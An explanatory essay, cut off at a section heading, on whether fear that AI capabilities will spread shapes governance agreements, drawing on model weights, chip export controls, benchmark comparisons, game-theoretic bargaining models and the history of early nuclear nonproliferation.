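# Does fear that a capability will spread from one centre shape AI governance agreements?

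## What is feared, and what would show that it shapes an agreement?

An agreement about artificial intelligence (AI) may be a declaration signed by two governments, an export licence for a shipment of chips, or a contract that lets a foreign bank use a company's best model. Its terms are what each party receives and what it must do or give up in return. American companies build most of the strongest AI models, so they and the US government set many of these terms. One worry in Washington is that a capability, once shared, will spread further than intended. Many officials voice this worry, but it is much harder to tell whether it changes the terms or whether they would have made the same decisions without it.

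Here, "the leader" means the state from which a capability could spread, together with its companies. In AI, this is usually the United States. "The rival" is a state that both competes and negotiates with the leader, usually China. "A third party" is any other state, company or non-state group that could obtain the capability. "Onward spread" means that whoever received a capability passes it to someone the leader did not choose.

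### What there is to share

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is a very large mathematical function containing numbers that are random at first. Developers adjust these numbers over a long run of computation until the function predicts text well, then adjust them further using specialised tasks and feedback, a stage called post-training. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable chips.

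Weights are ordinary computer files, though large ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is too much for a home computer with a consumer graphics card, but a company with a rack of servers could run the model. The servers don't need American chips either. IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026) reports Huawei's announcement that its own Ascend systems could run the model from the day the weights were released.

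Making a frontier model takes chips, data, engineers and a great deal of electricity, and these are not equally scarce. In the essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that Chinese developers lack. Developers in both countries train their models on largely the same, mostly Western, internet text. The specialised data used in post-training is increasingly important. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. Engineers move, but less than talk of returning talent suggests. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at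 US institutions in 2025. Qian is arguing against American alarm, so these figures come from one side of a dispute, but the conclusion that chips are the tightest constraint fits Washington's attention to them.

A leader can share or withhold chips, use of a model, or the weights themselves.

Because chips are physical, a government can stop them at the border with an export control, a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or knowledge may go to certain countries or people. US chip rules use a measure of computing power called total processing performance (TPP). Chips can still leave the leader's control through diversion, the movement of a controlled good from its licensed buyer to a forbidden one. A firm can also use remote access, renting the computing power of chips in another country to train its model without importing anything.

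With hosted access, customers use a model over a network while its owner keeps the weights. The owner can screen customers, watch for misuse and cut people off. Some of the model's ability can still leak through distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of another. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that many observers credit distillation with much of the recent progress of Chinese laboratories, though several of those laboratories deny it.

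A developer transfers a capability most completely by handing over the model's weights. The recipient can then run, alter and copy the model, and the developer cannot turn it off. Chips and hosted access can be supplied with safeguards, meaning inspections and technical measures that check whether a recipient keeps to the agreed use. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so after its release there is no list of recipients to inspect.

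### How far the capability has one centre

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. When it introduced version 5 of the index on 27 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, held the top five places. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. The best model whose weights were open or promised was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46. In November Anthropic released a stronger closed model, which scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro then stood at 47, so Anthropic's lead over it had grown from 12 points to 18 within weeks.

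That number needs some caution, because the change of version alone widened the index's gap between closed and open models from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, from October, shows the same Kimi model at 55 on the old version. The tests in the index had changed, and 60% of the new version rests on private questions or held-out answers. Perhaps developers of open models had tuned their models to the public tests, or the new mix of tasks may happen to suit the American models. Moonshot's own results, which IT之家 reproduces, show how much the choice of task matters. On a test of work in a computer terminal, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a test of scientific work in the same setting, it scored 38.1% against 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

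A ranking based on users' votes also puts American models ahead, but by a smaller margin. On the website Arena, users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the week to 22 November, its ten highest-ranked general models were all American, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's older Kimi K3, came 22nd, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The leader had 1,527 points and Kimi K3 had 1,488. On the usual reading of such scores, voters would prefer the leader in about 56% of direct comparisons.

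For open-weight models, the centre is China. In April 2026 the three leading ones were all Chinese, and Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best of them 6 points behind the leading closed model on an older index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the current leader, is also Chinese. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put the weights on the sharing site Hugging Face in early November, so any organisation with enough chips can now run the model independently.

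The gap is wider in chips. Nvidia, in California, designs the AI chips that developers most want, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50 quadrillion low-precision operations per second for running models, and Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion. The Nvidia chip also has twice the memory. These specifications are for single chips and don't show how many each firm can produce. China could make up part of the difference with larger numbers of chips.

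The United States controls access to the most capable models and, with Taiwan, to the best hardware, but not to models some months behind. Any account of what American terms achieve has to start from the fact that a customer whom Anthropic turns away can download Kimi K3.1 Pro the same afternoon.

### Fear of the rival and fear of third parties

People who speak of AI "spreading" often conflate two fears. One is that the rival itself will catch up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has urged democracies to keep their "AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" (quoted by Qian). VOA reports that President Trump does not want to share the American lead with China, even though the two governments agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about dangerous AI incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can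 catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation.

The other fear is that the capability will pass to third parties such as criminals or terrorists. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and criminals could exploit such flaws. The Chinese company Moonshot has a similar concern. It took cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit malicious use, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports. Moonshot accepted a weaker product for a modest reduction in capability. By its own figures, the released model solves 81% of the problems on one hard security test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction.

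The distinction matters because the two fears call for different approaches to the rival. If the danger is that China grows stronger, almost anything useful it receives is a loss, but China is a possible partner in keeping models from terrorist groups, since it would suffer too if they obtained one. Research on the subject treats the two fears separately. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, a strategy by Hendrycks and colleagues, treats deterring other great powers and keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors as separate tasks. Another, by Boudreaux and colleagues, traces the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a moment when the superpowers, though still rivals, both saw a benefit in limiting how many other countries had the bomb.

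In practice the fears overlap. If a Chinese laboratory catches up and then publishes its weights, every third party with enough servers can use the model too. A data centre in a third country may rent its chips to Chinese developers, in which case the feared recipient is the rival. Onward spread can therefore reach either the rival or a criminal. A direct sale of chips to China involves no onward spread if the buyer keeps them, so a ban on such sales may be motivated entirely by fear of the rival.

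### What fear could do to the terms

The most obvious effect of this fear is that the leader refuses to sell, license or publish the capability. The leader may also attach conditions to access, as Anthropic does by offering one underlying model in two forms. Paying subscribers get Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*).

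Fear can also make terms more generous. A leader that cannot prevent others from building a capability may offer them something for holding back. Hatz discusses one such proposal, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits broadly, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stayed outside. Concessions, as well as bans and denials, can therefore be evidence that fear shaped an agreement.

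None of these effects proves its own cause. A company may refuse to publish weights because it fears terrorists or because it wants to go on charging for the model. Fear of spread shapes a term if the case passes three checks:

1. Officials, or the company that sets the term, give spread as the reason.
2. The term would reduce spread if the parties kept to it.
3. The term moves when the estimated risk of spread moves.

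The stated reason for an agreement is the easiest evidence to find and the weakest, because security sounds better than commerce and a reason is easy to give. The standard warning is the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. Under it, states would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international body with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States presented this as control of a terrible weapon. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. The plan's text fits both descriptions. Silence is also poor evidence that a government has no fear of a capability spreading, since it may hide a real fear of leaks to avoid insulting an ally.

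Some terms can be ruled out as evidence that fear of spread shaped an agreement, because they would not reduce spread. For example, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro requires a firm to sign a separate agreement if it sells the model as a service and takes more than $20 million a year, and it requires very large products to display the model's name. These conditions concern money and credit, and they do not limit spread, since anyone may still pass the weights on. However, many terms that would reduce spread are not evidence of this fear either, because any term that protects a company's revenue from copying also makes copying slower.

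Change over time is the most telling of the three. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese entities after a scandal involving Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed. The scandal had made leakage look more likely. The rules also seem to be having an effect, since the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it lacks advanced chips. The tightening looks like a response to fear of spread to a rival, but it isn't evidence of concern about spread to criminals.

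The relevant risk is the one officials believed in at the time, which may differ from what benchmarks measure. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and got no clear answer. Evaluations had put Chinese models behind throughout the previous year, yet talk of China catching up continued. An investigator therefore needs a record from before the decision that shows how the risk was estimated, such as an enforcement case, a test result or an intelligence assessment. Inferring the fear from the strictness of the rule would be circular. It also matters whether terms loosen when the estimated risk falls. If they only tighten when it rises, a wish to stay ahead would explain the pattern about as well as fear of spread does.

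## Why would fear of spread change what a rival is offered?

Political scientists who study bargaining between states have found that fear of spread makes a leader offer its rival less under some conditions and more under others. They developed their theory to explain wars and nuclear programmes, so their papers are about when a state will attack, while AI negotiators argue about licences and chips. The results still carry over better than one might expect. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, treats war as one of several damaging things that states do when bargaining fails, along with arms races, tariffs and restrictions on foreign investment. In this account, a state goes to war only when war offers the most gain for the losses involved. A result about when a leader would fight is therefore also a rough guide to when it would rather accept the losses from refusing an agreement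 than sign one.

### The commitment problem

Suppose two states dispute a territory. War is costly, so there is always some division that both would prefer to fighting. But if one state is growing stronger, it will be able to demand a better division later, and it cannot credibly promise now that it won't. This is called the commitment problem. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger.

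*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) gives a simple version with two periods. In each period the rising state proposes a division of territory, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory until the end of the game. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rising state would win a war 20% of the time today and 60% of the time tomorrow, and that both states care about tomorrow as much as today. If the declining state fights now, it has an 80% chance of holding the territory for both periods, which is worth 1.6 less the cost of war. If it waits, it can get at most the whole territory today, worth 1. Tomorrow the rising state will leave it only what it could get by fighting then, which is 0.4 less the cost of war. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.4 less the cost of war, so the declining state fights now. The rising state would give up the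 whole territory today to avoid this, but even that is too little. When both periods count equally, war follows if the rising state's chance of victory more than doubles.

Chadefaux thinks this account leaves out an obvious remedy, which is for the rising state to give up some of its future strength. States have made military concessions before. In July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered his troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. When Chadefaux lets his two states bargain over the resources that produce strength as well as over territory, war disappears from the model, however large or fast the shift in power. It returns if such bargains are impossible or too burdensome, for example because a third state has a stake in them or domestic politics obstructs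 them. It can also return if one state cares more about the future than the other.

An agreement to limit a weapons programme is a bargain over this kind of strength. So whether fear of spread leads to conflict or to a deal depends in large part on whether the parties can bargain over the capability itself.

### When a new weapon may spread

In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) apply the commitment problem to a technology that one state, the leader, has and another, the rival, may soon get. In their model, the two states share a stream of benefits. In each period, one proposes a new division, and the other accepts it, keeps the existing division, or starts a war. War ends the bargaining. The winner takes all the benefits from then on, and both states suffer losses from the war in every later period. If they stay at peace, there is some chance that the rival acquires the technology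 before the next period. Once it does, the leader is less likely to win a war, and the rival can demand a larger share of the benefits.

Rearranged, Bas and Coe's condition for war is:

δ/(1 − δ) × λ × (D − C) > 1 − W

Here λ is the chance in each period that the rival gets the technology, and D is the resulting drop in the leader's probability of winning a war. C is the combined cost of war to both sides. W is what fighting now would be worth to the leader per period, on a scale where all the benefits together are worth 1. The discount factor δ measures how much the players care about the next period compared with this one, so δ/(1 − δ) is the combined weight of all later periods. The left-hand side is what the leader can expect to lose later by waiting. The right-hand side is what the leader gains today if the rival concedes everything to avoid war.

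Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader has a 90% chance of winning while it alone has the technology and a 50% chance once the rival has it too. If they fight, each side loses a tenth of the benefits per period. δ is 0.9, so later periods together count nine times as much as the present one. The leader then attacks if the rival's chance of success exceeds about 11% per period. Below that, the rival can offer enough to keep the peace.

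The size of the shift matters because a loss smaller than what the two sides together would lose by fighting is never worth a war. In this example, if the leader's chance of winning fell only from 90% to 70%, it would stay at peace even if it were certain the rival would succeed. Likelihood matters because a large but unlikely shift gives the leader little reason to act now. Durability matters because a lasting shift hurts the leader in every later period. If the leader expected to regain its advantage soon, it would have less reason to fight.

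Bas and Coe illustrate the mechanism with the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes on the northern coast got muskets from European traders and attacked tribes to the south that had none. The northern tribes had a large advantage, but it was unlikely to last because they expected the traders' ships to reach their neighbours soon. The fighting lasted almost thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter.

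In this model, fear of spread makes the rival's terms worse. The leader expects to lose out once the rival has the technology, so it demands a larger share now as compensation. The rival's terms improve only after it has the technology, when the leader has to take its strength into account. Bas and Coe see something like this in the early Cold War. Before the Soviet Union had the bomb, it took care not to provoke the United States into war. Afterwards it became more aggressive, approving North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

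They also ask why the United States didn't attack before the first Soviet test in 1949. In the simplest model the chance of spread is constant, but a weapons programme usually gets closer to success with time. A leader facing a rising risk may put off war until success looks near. American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb by 1953 and thought a test in 1951 or 1952 unlikely. On those estimates the United States had time to wait, but the Soviet Union was lucky and succeeded early. The estimates were wrong partly because the Americans didn't know how far Soviet spies had penetrated their own programme.

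Other scholars attribute American restraint to the cost of a war the country had not prepared for, or to moral objections to an unprovoked attack. Bas and Coe reply that the United States built up its forces in two years once it decided to, so the lack of preparation itself needs explaining. They concede that their model can't settle the matter.

The model has a more serious limitation for studying agreements, which is that Bas and Coe assume neither side can monitor the other well enough to enforce a ban on acquiring the technology. This assumption rules out Chadefaux's remedy. They also doubt that the rival could buy the leader off with territory or other resources, because if the technology matters a great deal, the necessary transfers would soon threaten the rival's survival. These assumptions are reasonable for muskets arriving on unpredictable ships, but they make the model a poor guide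 to cases where inspection works.

Another result is that states can go to war even over a technology that nobody has yet, if both sides know what is coming and expect it to favour one of them. But most new technologies change the military balance only a little, so states that can't predict the next one have little reason to fight over it. By the same reasoning, a government that has no clear idea what the next AI models will do should be less willing to make large sacrifices to keep them from a rival. It might still make them if it thought a few extreme outcomes were likely.

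### When the leader cannot see how far the rival has got

In a thesis chapter he wrote with Bas, Coe models a rival that chooses whether to develop a weapon and a leader that has only patchy intelligence about whether work is under way and how far it has gone. The leader first decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, it makes an offer, which the rival can accept or answer with war. A rival that accepts can still work on the weapon. To get it, the rival has to overcome two technical hurdles, and chance determines how long each takes.

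War can break out either when the leader learns that the rival has cleared the first hurdle or when it has heard nothing for so long that it no longer dares to wait. In the second case, it may attack a programme that was nowhere near success. The rival may also succeed while the leader still thinks it has plenty of time. Much of what looks like a change of policy, such as a crisis that flares up and then fades, can come from chance progress and chance discoveries while both states' aims stay the same.

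Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, report that a programme's progress and the intelligence estimates of it explain most actual encounters between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker. They also find that slowing a programme down, or watching it more closely, can make the bomb's spread more likely. In his thesis, Coe suggests why slowing a programme might have this effect. A rival that advances quickly arouses suspicion sooner and is more likely to be attacked. Slower progress makes the leader more patient and gives the rival more time to get lucky.

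It is hard to judge a leader's motives by whether its terms change with the estimated risk, because the leader may do nothing for years while the danger seems distant, then suddenly make a large offer or a threat. Its years of inaction would not show that it was unafraid of spread. The date it received intelligence about the danger would matter more than the average strictness of its policy.

Bas and Coe argue in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018) that a negotiated deal is possible only if the alternative is a costly conflict. A deal is most likely when the rival's programme is rudimentary or when the leader believes it is close to success, and least likely in between. Early deals rely on the threat of sanctions and late deals on the threat of immediate conflict, but late deals give the rival better terms. A rival that expects those terms will turn down the early deal and continue its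 programme, so a leader that offers more as the danger grows may be encouraging its rival to press ahead.

A leader may also offer a rival better terms because it has fewer other ways to stop spread. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that the United States is losing the strengths that made its nonproliferation policy effective, so it will be less able to make such deals and will have to "pay more" when it does. If a leader offers better terms than it did ten years ago, the change could reflect greater fear of spread, fewer alternatives, or both. To separate these explanations, one would have to know what the leader could credibly threaten at each date.

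### Leaders that keep others out together

A state whose own programme the leader fears gets better terms if the deal is made late. Fear of spread can also improve the terms for a rival that already has the capability, if the leader wants its help against everyone else.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the two superpowers colluded in this way. Stopping a determined state takes threats and sanctions, which also burden the states that impose them. The superpowers could bear that burden for a few states, but only if most of the others voluntarily went without the bomb as part of a broader bargain. Their restraint depended on the coercion. Hal Brands, discussing the paper in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), explains that a state is more willing to go without the bomb if it expects the great powers to stop its peers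 from getting one. By working together, the superpowers shared the burden of enforcement, and neither could exploit the other's restraint.

The rival receives no technology under this arrangement, but it gains a partner in enforcement and, perhaps more importantly, some influence over whom the leader will help. The Soviet Union cared a great deal about whether West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons. An American refusal to share them with an ally could therefore benefit Moscow, even though it left the Soviet arsenal unchanged.

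This works only if both powers see spread to third parties as a danger and each can control its own side. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers came to share this fear after the early spread of nuclear weapons disrupted politics within their alliances. They support the argument with negotiating history and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer, doubts their account of the cause and gives more weight to Soviet concern about West Germany and to strategic parity, which left both superpowers vulnerable and pushed them to accept the existing order in Europe.

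Nuti's objection matters beyond the history because, if parity was necessary, fear of third parties would do little to make a leader cooperate while it still hoped to stay well ahead. Cooperation may also weaken over time, since two governments can agree that a third should not have a weapon and still fear each other more. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) describes superpower cooperation as the historical foundation of nonproliferation and warns that great-power competition is now eroding it.

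### Sharing some knowledge in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), considers a rival that is behind but still racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes. Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader in AI could likewise share some of its knowledge with a rival that agrees not to pursue the most powerful systems.

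In the model, both players can pay for research in each round. Research sometimes yields a discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both players. A discovery is useful to any player that has it, and more useful if the other player doesn't. At some unknown point, a discovery will produce "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race and gives the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting loss. After each round, the player with more knowledge can share any part of its extra knowledge with the other.

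Without an agreement, the players may race until one of them wins, or the rival may drop out once it falls too far behind. Under an agreement, the rival does no research, and the leader shares an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the agreement, the race resumes permanently. The rival gets a growing stock of useful knowledge for free, the leader secures its victory, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments.

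A rival close behind may reject such an agreement and try to win instead, while a leader far ahead may see no reason to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the rival would break the agreement if it were one discovery behind, and the leader would break it if the gap were three or more. Both would keep to it only at a gap of two. They call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant rival would keep researching, but not so valuable that both sides always prefer to race.

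Greater fear can make the agreement possible. In the example, the penalty for losing the race is 4 per period, where a period of research costs 1. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty to 1, no gap between the leader and the rival allows an agreement. The rival would give up the race however close it was, but the leader would no longer share at any distance. Higher stakes make the leader willing to share with a rival further behind. The leader fears the rival itself, but still offers it more because the agreement removes the rival's chance of winning.

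If the leader pays the rival to stop racing but shares no knowledge, the leader pulls further ahead with every discovery. Eventually the rival may be too far behind to race, and the leader can stop paying. The rival can foresee this and will return to the race before it happens. The leader can foresee that return, so the agreement may unravel before it begins. Sharing knowledge keeps the rival close enough to threaten a return, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. However, payments can last long enough to work if discoveries are rare, and for some values in the model only payments work.

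Stafford and Trager also test what happens when the rival can cheat by researching in secret. It might then reach the breakthrough first while still receiving the leader's discoveries. For some parameter values, this temptation makes the agreement fail. For others, the cost of research and the risk of an accident, which would reveal the secret work, outweigh the chance of winning. In a separate version, the rival can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader has to share one at fixed intervals. That can work too, although an unlucky leader may eventually have nothing left to share.

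The model's most important omission is the third party. Knowledge goes from the leader to the rival, which can use it without any risk of accident, and nobody steals it or passes it on. A leader that feared onward spread would have to subtract that danger from the benefits of the agreement. In the basic version of the model, both players also know the size of the gap, which would be hard in practice. For instance, the measured gap between closed and open AI models widened when Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index. An error of that kind could put two governments outside the Goldilocks range without either knowing it.

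### Being close enough to bargain

A rival may also start or continue a programme because others will offer it concessions to stop. The political scientist Tristan Volpe makes this argument about nuclear weapons in *Leveraging Latency* (2023), where "latency" means the ability to build a weapon that one hasn't yet built. To win concessions, a state has to convince others that it will go ahead if it gets nothing and hold back if it gets what it wants. The threat isn't credible if the state has too little capability, and the promise is hard to believe if it has too much.

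Bas and Coe reach a related result in their chapter. Progress towards a weapon can win a state a better deal, and the prospect of that deal may motivate its early efforts as much as the weapon itself. They differ from Volpe on timing. Volpe argues that a state's bargaining position is best at an intermediate level of capability, whereas Bas and Coe expect deals at the beginning of a programme or near its end. They may be measuring different things, since a state can be technically halfway to a weapon while the government watching it believes it is dangerously close.

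This kind of leverage works only if the leader would rather make concessions than attack or let the programme succeed. The leader also has to know about the programme before it will offer anything, but as Bas and Coe showed in 2012, a rival that might be attacked does well to hide its progress. A leader that can see that progress knows when to strike. The rival can't just say that it is progressing slowly, because every rival would say so and the leader will ignore claims it can't check. Inspections could prove that progress is slow, but a rival that is progressing fast has good reason to delay them. And if the leader does make concessions, other states may conclude that starting their own programmes would be worthwhile.

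### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula shows when these arguments point towards better terms and when they point towards worse ones. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. The most that a leader will concede to a rival is

T = (s0 − s1) × H − P

where s0 is the chance of onward spread without a deal and s1 the chance with one. H is the harm that spread would do, and P is the value of the lead that the leader gives up by signing.

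| | s0 | s1 | H | P | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deal reduces spread | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100 | 12 | 8 |
| The same deal, twice the harm | 0.30 | 0.10 | 200 | 12 | 28 |
| The deal increases spread | 0.30 | 0.40 | 100 | 12 | −22 |
| The same deal, twice the harm | 0.30 | 0.40 | 200 | 12 | −32 |

In the top row, the deal cuts the chance of spread by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20 to the leader. Giving up some of its lead loses it 12, so it will concede up to 8. A rival that needs at least 5 will sign, and the two will settle between 5 and 8. If the leader comes to think spread would be twice as harmful, it will concede up to 28. The rival may not get all 28, but it has much more to bargain for.

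If the deal itself makes spread more likely, for example by putting the capability in more hands, greater fear of spread worsens the rival's terms instead of improving them as it does when a deal reduces spread. T starts at −22, meaning that the leader would want a payment of 22 before it signed. When the harm doubles, the leader wants 32.

Of the two fears distinguished earlier, fear of criminals or terrorists raises H. Fear that the deal will strengthen the rival raises P, which always makes the terms worse for the rival. In the top row, a P of 20 would leave the leader with nothing to offer. Stafford and Trager's leader is a special case. It fears losing to the rival, but its deal prevents that loss, so this fear also belongs in H. The weakness of the leader that Bell and colleagues describe raises s0. If that leader has lost other means of preventing spread, so that s0 is 0.40 while s1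 is still 0.10, it will concede up to 18 even though it thinks spread is no more harmful than before.

The formula leaves out cheating. Suppose the chance of spread is 0.10 if the rival keeps its word and 0.40 if it doesn't, and the leader thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival will keep its word. The average s1 is 0.22, and T falls from 8 to −4. The leader would have to be 90% confident that the rival would keep its word before it could offer the 5 that the rival needs. Verification could supply some of that confidence, but inspectors cost money and may learn things that either side would rather keep secret. Both would reduce what the parties can divide between them.

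It also leaves out other rivals. If three states each had an independent 11% chance of passing the capability on, the total risk would be about 30%, as in the example. A deal that stopped one of them would reduce the risk only to about 21%, which is worth less to the leader than the 12 it gives up. The leader would refuse such a deal with any one of the three alone, but it would accept a deal that stopped all three for the same 12, because it would be willing to concede up to 17.5 for that.

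## What terms did fear of nuclear spread produce?

In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb. Over the following decades, its terms for sharing nuclear knowledge, material and equipment with other states ranged from a ban on almost all sharing to help with designing weapons. Many of the records are now public, so for several of these decisions one can compare the reasons officials gave with the terms they set and what they knew at the time.

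### Congress cuts off Britain

Britain had helped to start the bomb project. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two countries pooled their work and promised not to tell third parties about it without each other's consent. A year later President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill privately agreed that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this agreement with Churchill.

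Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Truman signed in August. It prohibited sharing information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against destructive use existed. It also barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from supplying any foreign government with fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear explosion. Neither restriction made an exception for Britain. Anyone who passed on secret data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death.

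Fear of leaks changed the wording of Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which had originally raised the possibility of some scientific exchange with other countries. In February 1946, while the bill was before Congress, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime nuclear project in Montreal. The section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information".

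But American officials had been reluctant to help Britain even before the news broke. In November 1945 Truman signed a memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation". He later told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he had meant only basic science and had never intended to hand over designs for plutonium plants. In a memorandum for the State Department, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson adds that American negotiators doubted the wisdom of helping to build such plants in a country so exposed in a future war.

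The refusal did not stop Britain, which secretly began a weapons programme in January 1947. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Brown concludes that Britain built the bomb partly because it distrusted the United States and wanted to remain a great power, and partly because it feared the Soviet Union. The Act may have hastened the decision, but British officials had begun planning for plutonium production in September 1945, almost a year before it became law.

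Britain obtained slightly better terms in January 1948 because the United States needed more uranium. The two countries had been splitting new ore equally, so Britain was accumulating more than it could use while the American programme ran short. Under the new arrangement, the United States took most of the ore, and Britain gave up the Quebec Agreement, including its right to withhold consent to the use of the bomb. In return, Britain received information in nine agreed areas. Arneson lists five American aims for these talks, of which four concerned uranium and none concerned stopping a British bomb.

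Britain pressed for full collaboration after the first Soviet test in 1949. Its hopes ended in early 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, confessed that he had given the Soviet Union bomb secrets from his wartime work at Los Alamos. Supporters of the 1946 Act had feared this kind of onward spread, and it had happened through a very close ally.

### The Baruch Plan

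On paper, the United States offered the Soviet Union more than it would give Britain. In June 1946, two months before Truman signed the Act, his envoy Bernard Baruch presented the plan for an international nuclear monopoly to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed that the new authority's control begin with uranium mines and include all research on atomic explosives. Once those controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the authority its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. The American *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), on which the plan drew, had suggested releasing information in at least four stages.

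Fear of spread explains one of the most contentious terms, Baruch's insistence that no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but that a state which seized one of the authority's plants might do it in twelve months, which would leave no time for a long debate about punishment.

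The Soviet Union wanted the opposite sequence, because Baruch's timetable would have required it to open its mines and plants while the United States still had bombs. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported the Soviet counter-proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. According to an account by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, Washington was demobilising its conventional forces and saw the bomb as protection against Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet plan would have removed that protection. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made adoption impossible.

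Better terms might not have changed the outcome. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that careful Soviet diplomacy at the UN does not prove that Moscow thought an agreement possible or even desirable. In the magazine *Asterisk*, nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud quotes Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counter-proposal and wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

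Fear that the monopoly would end helps explain why Washington made any offer. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces the plan to Roosevelt's scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant. They expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most and thought only international agreements could then provide security.

### Help for a state that already had the bomb

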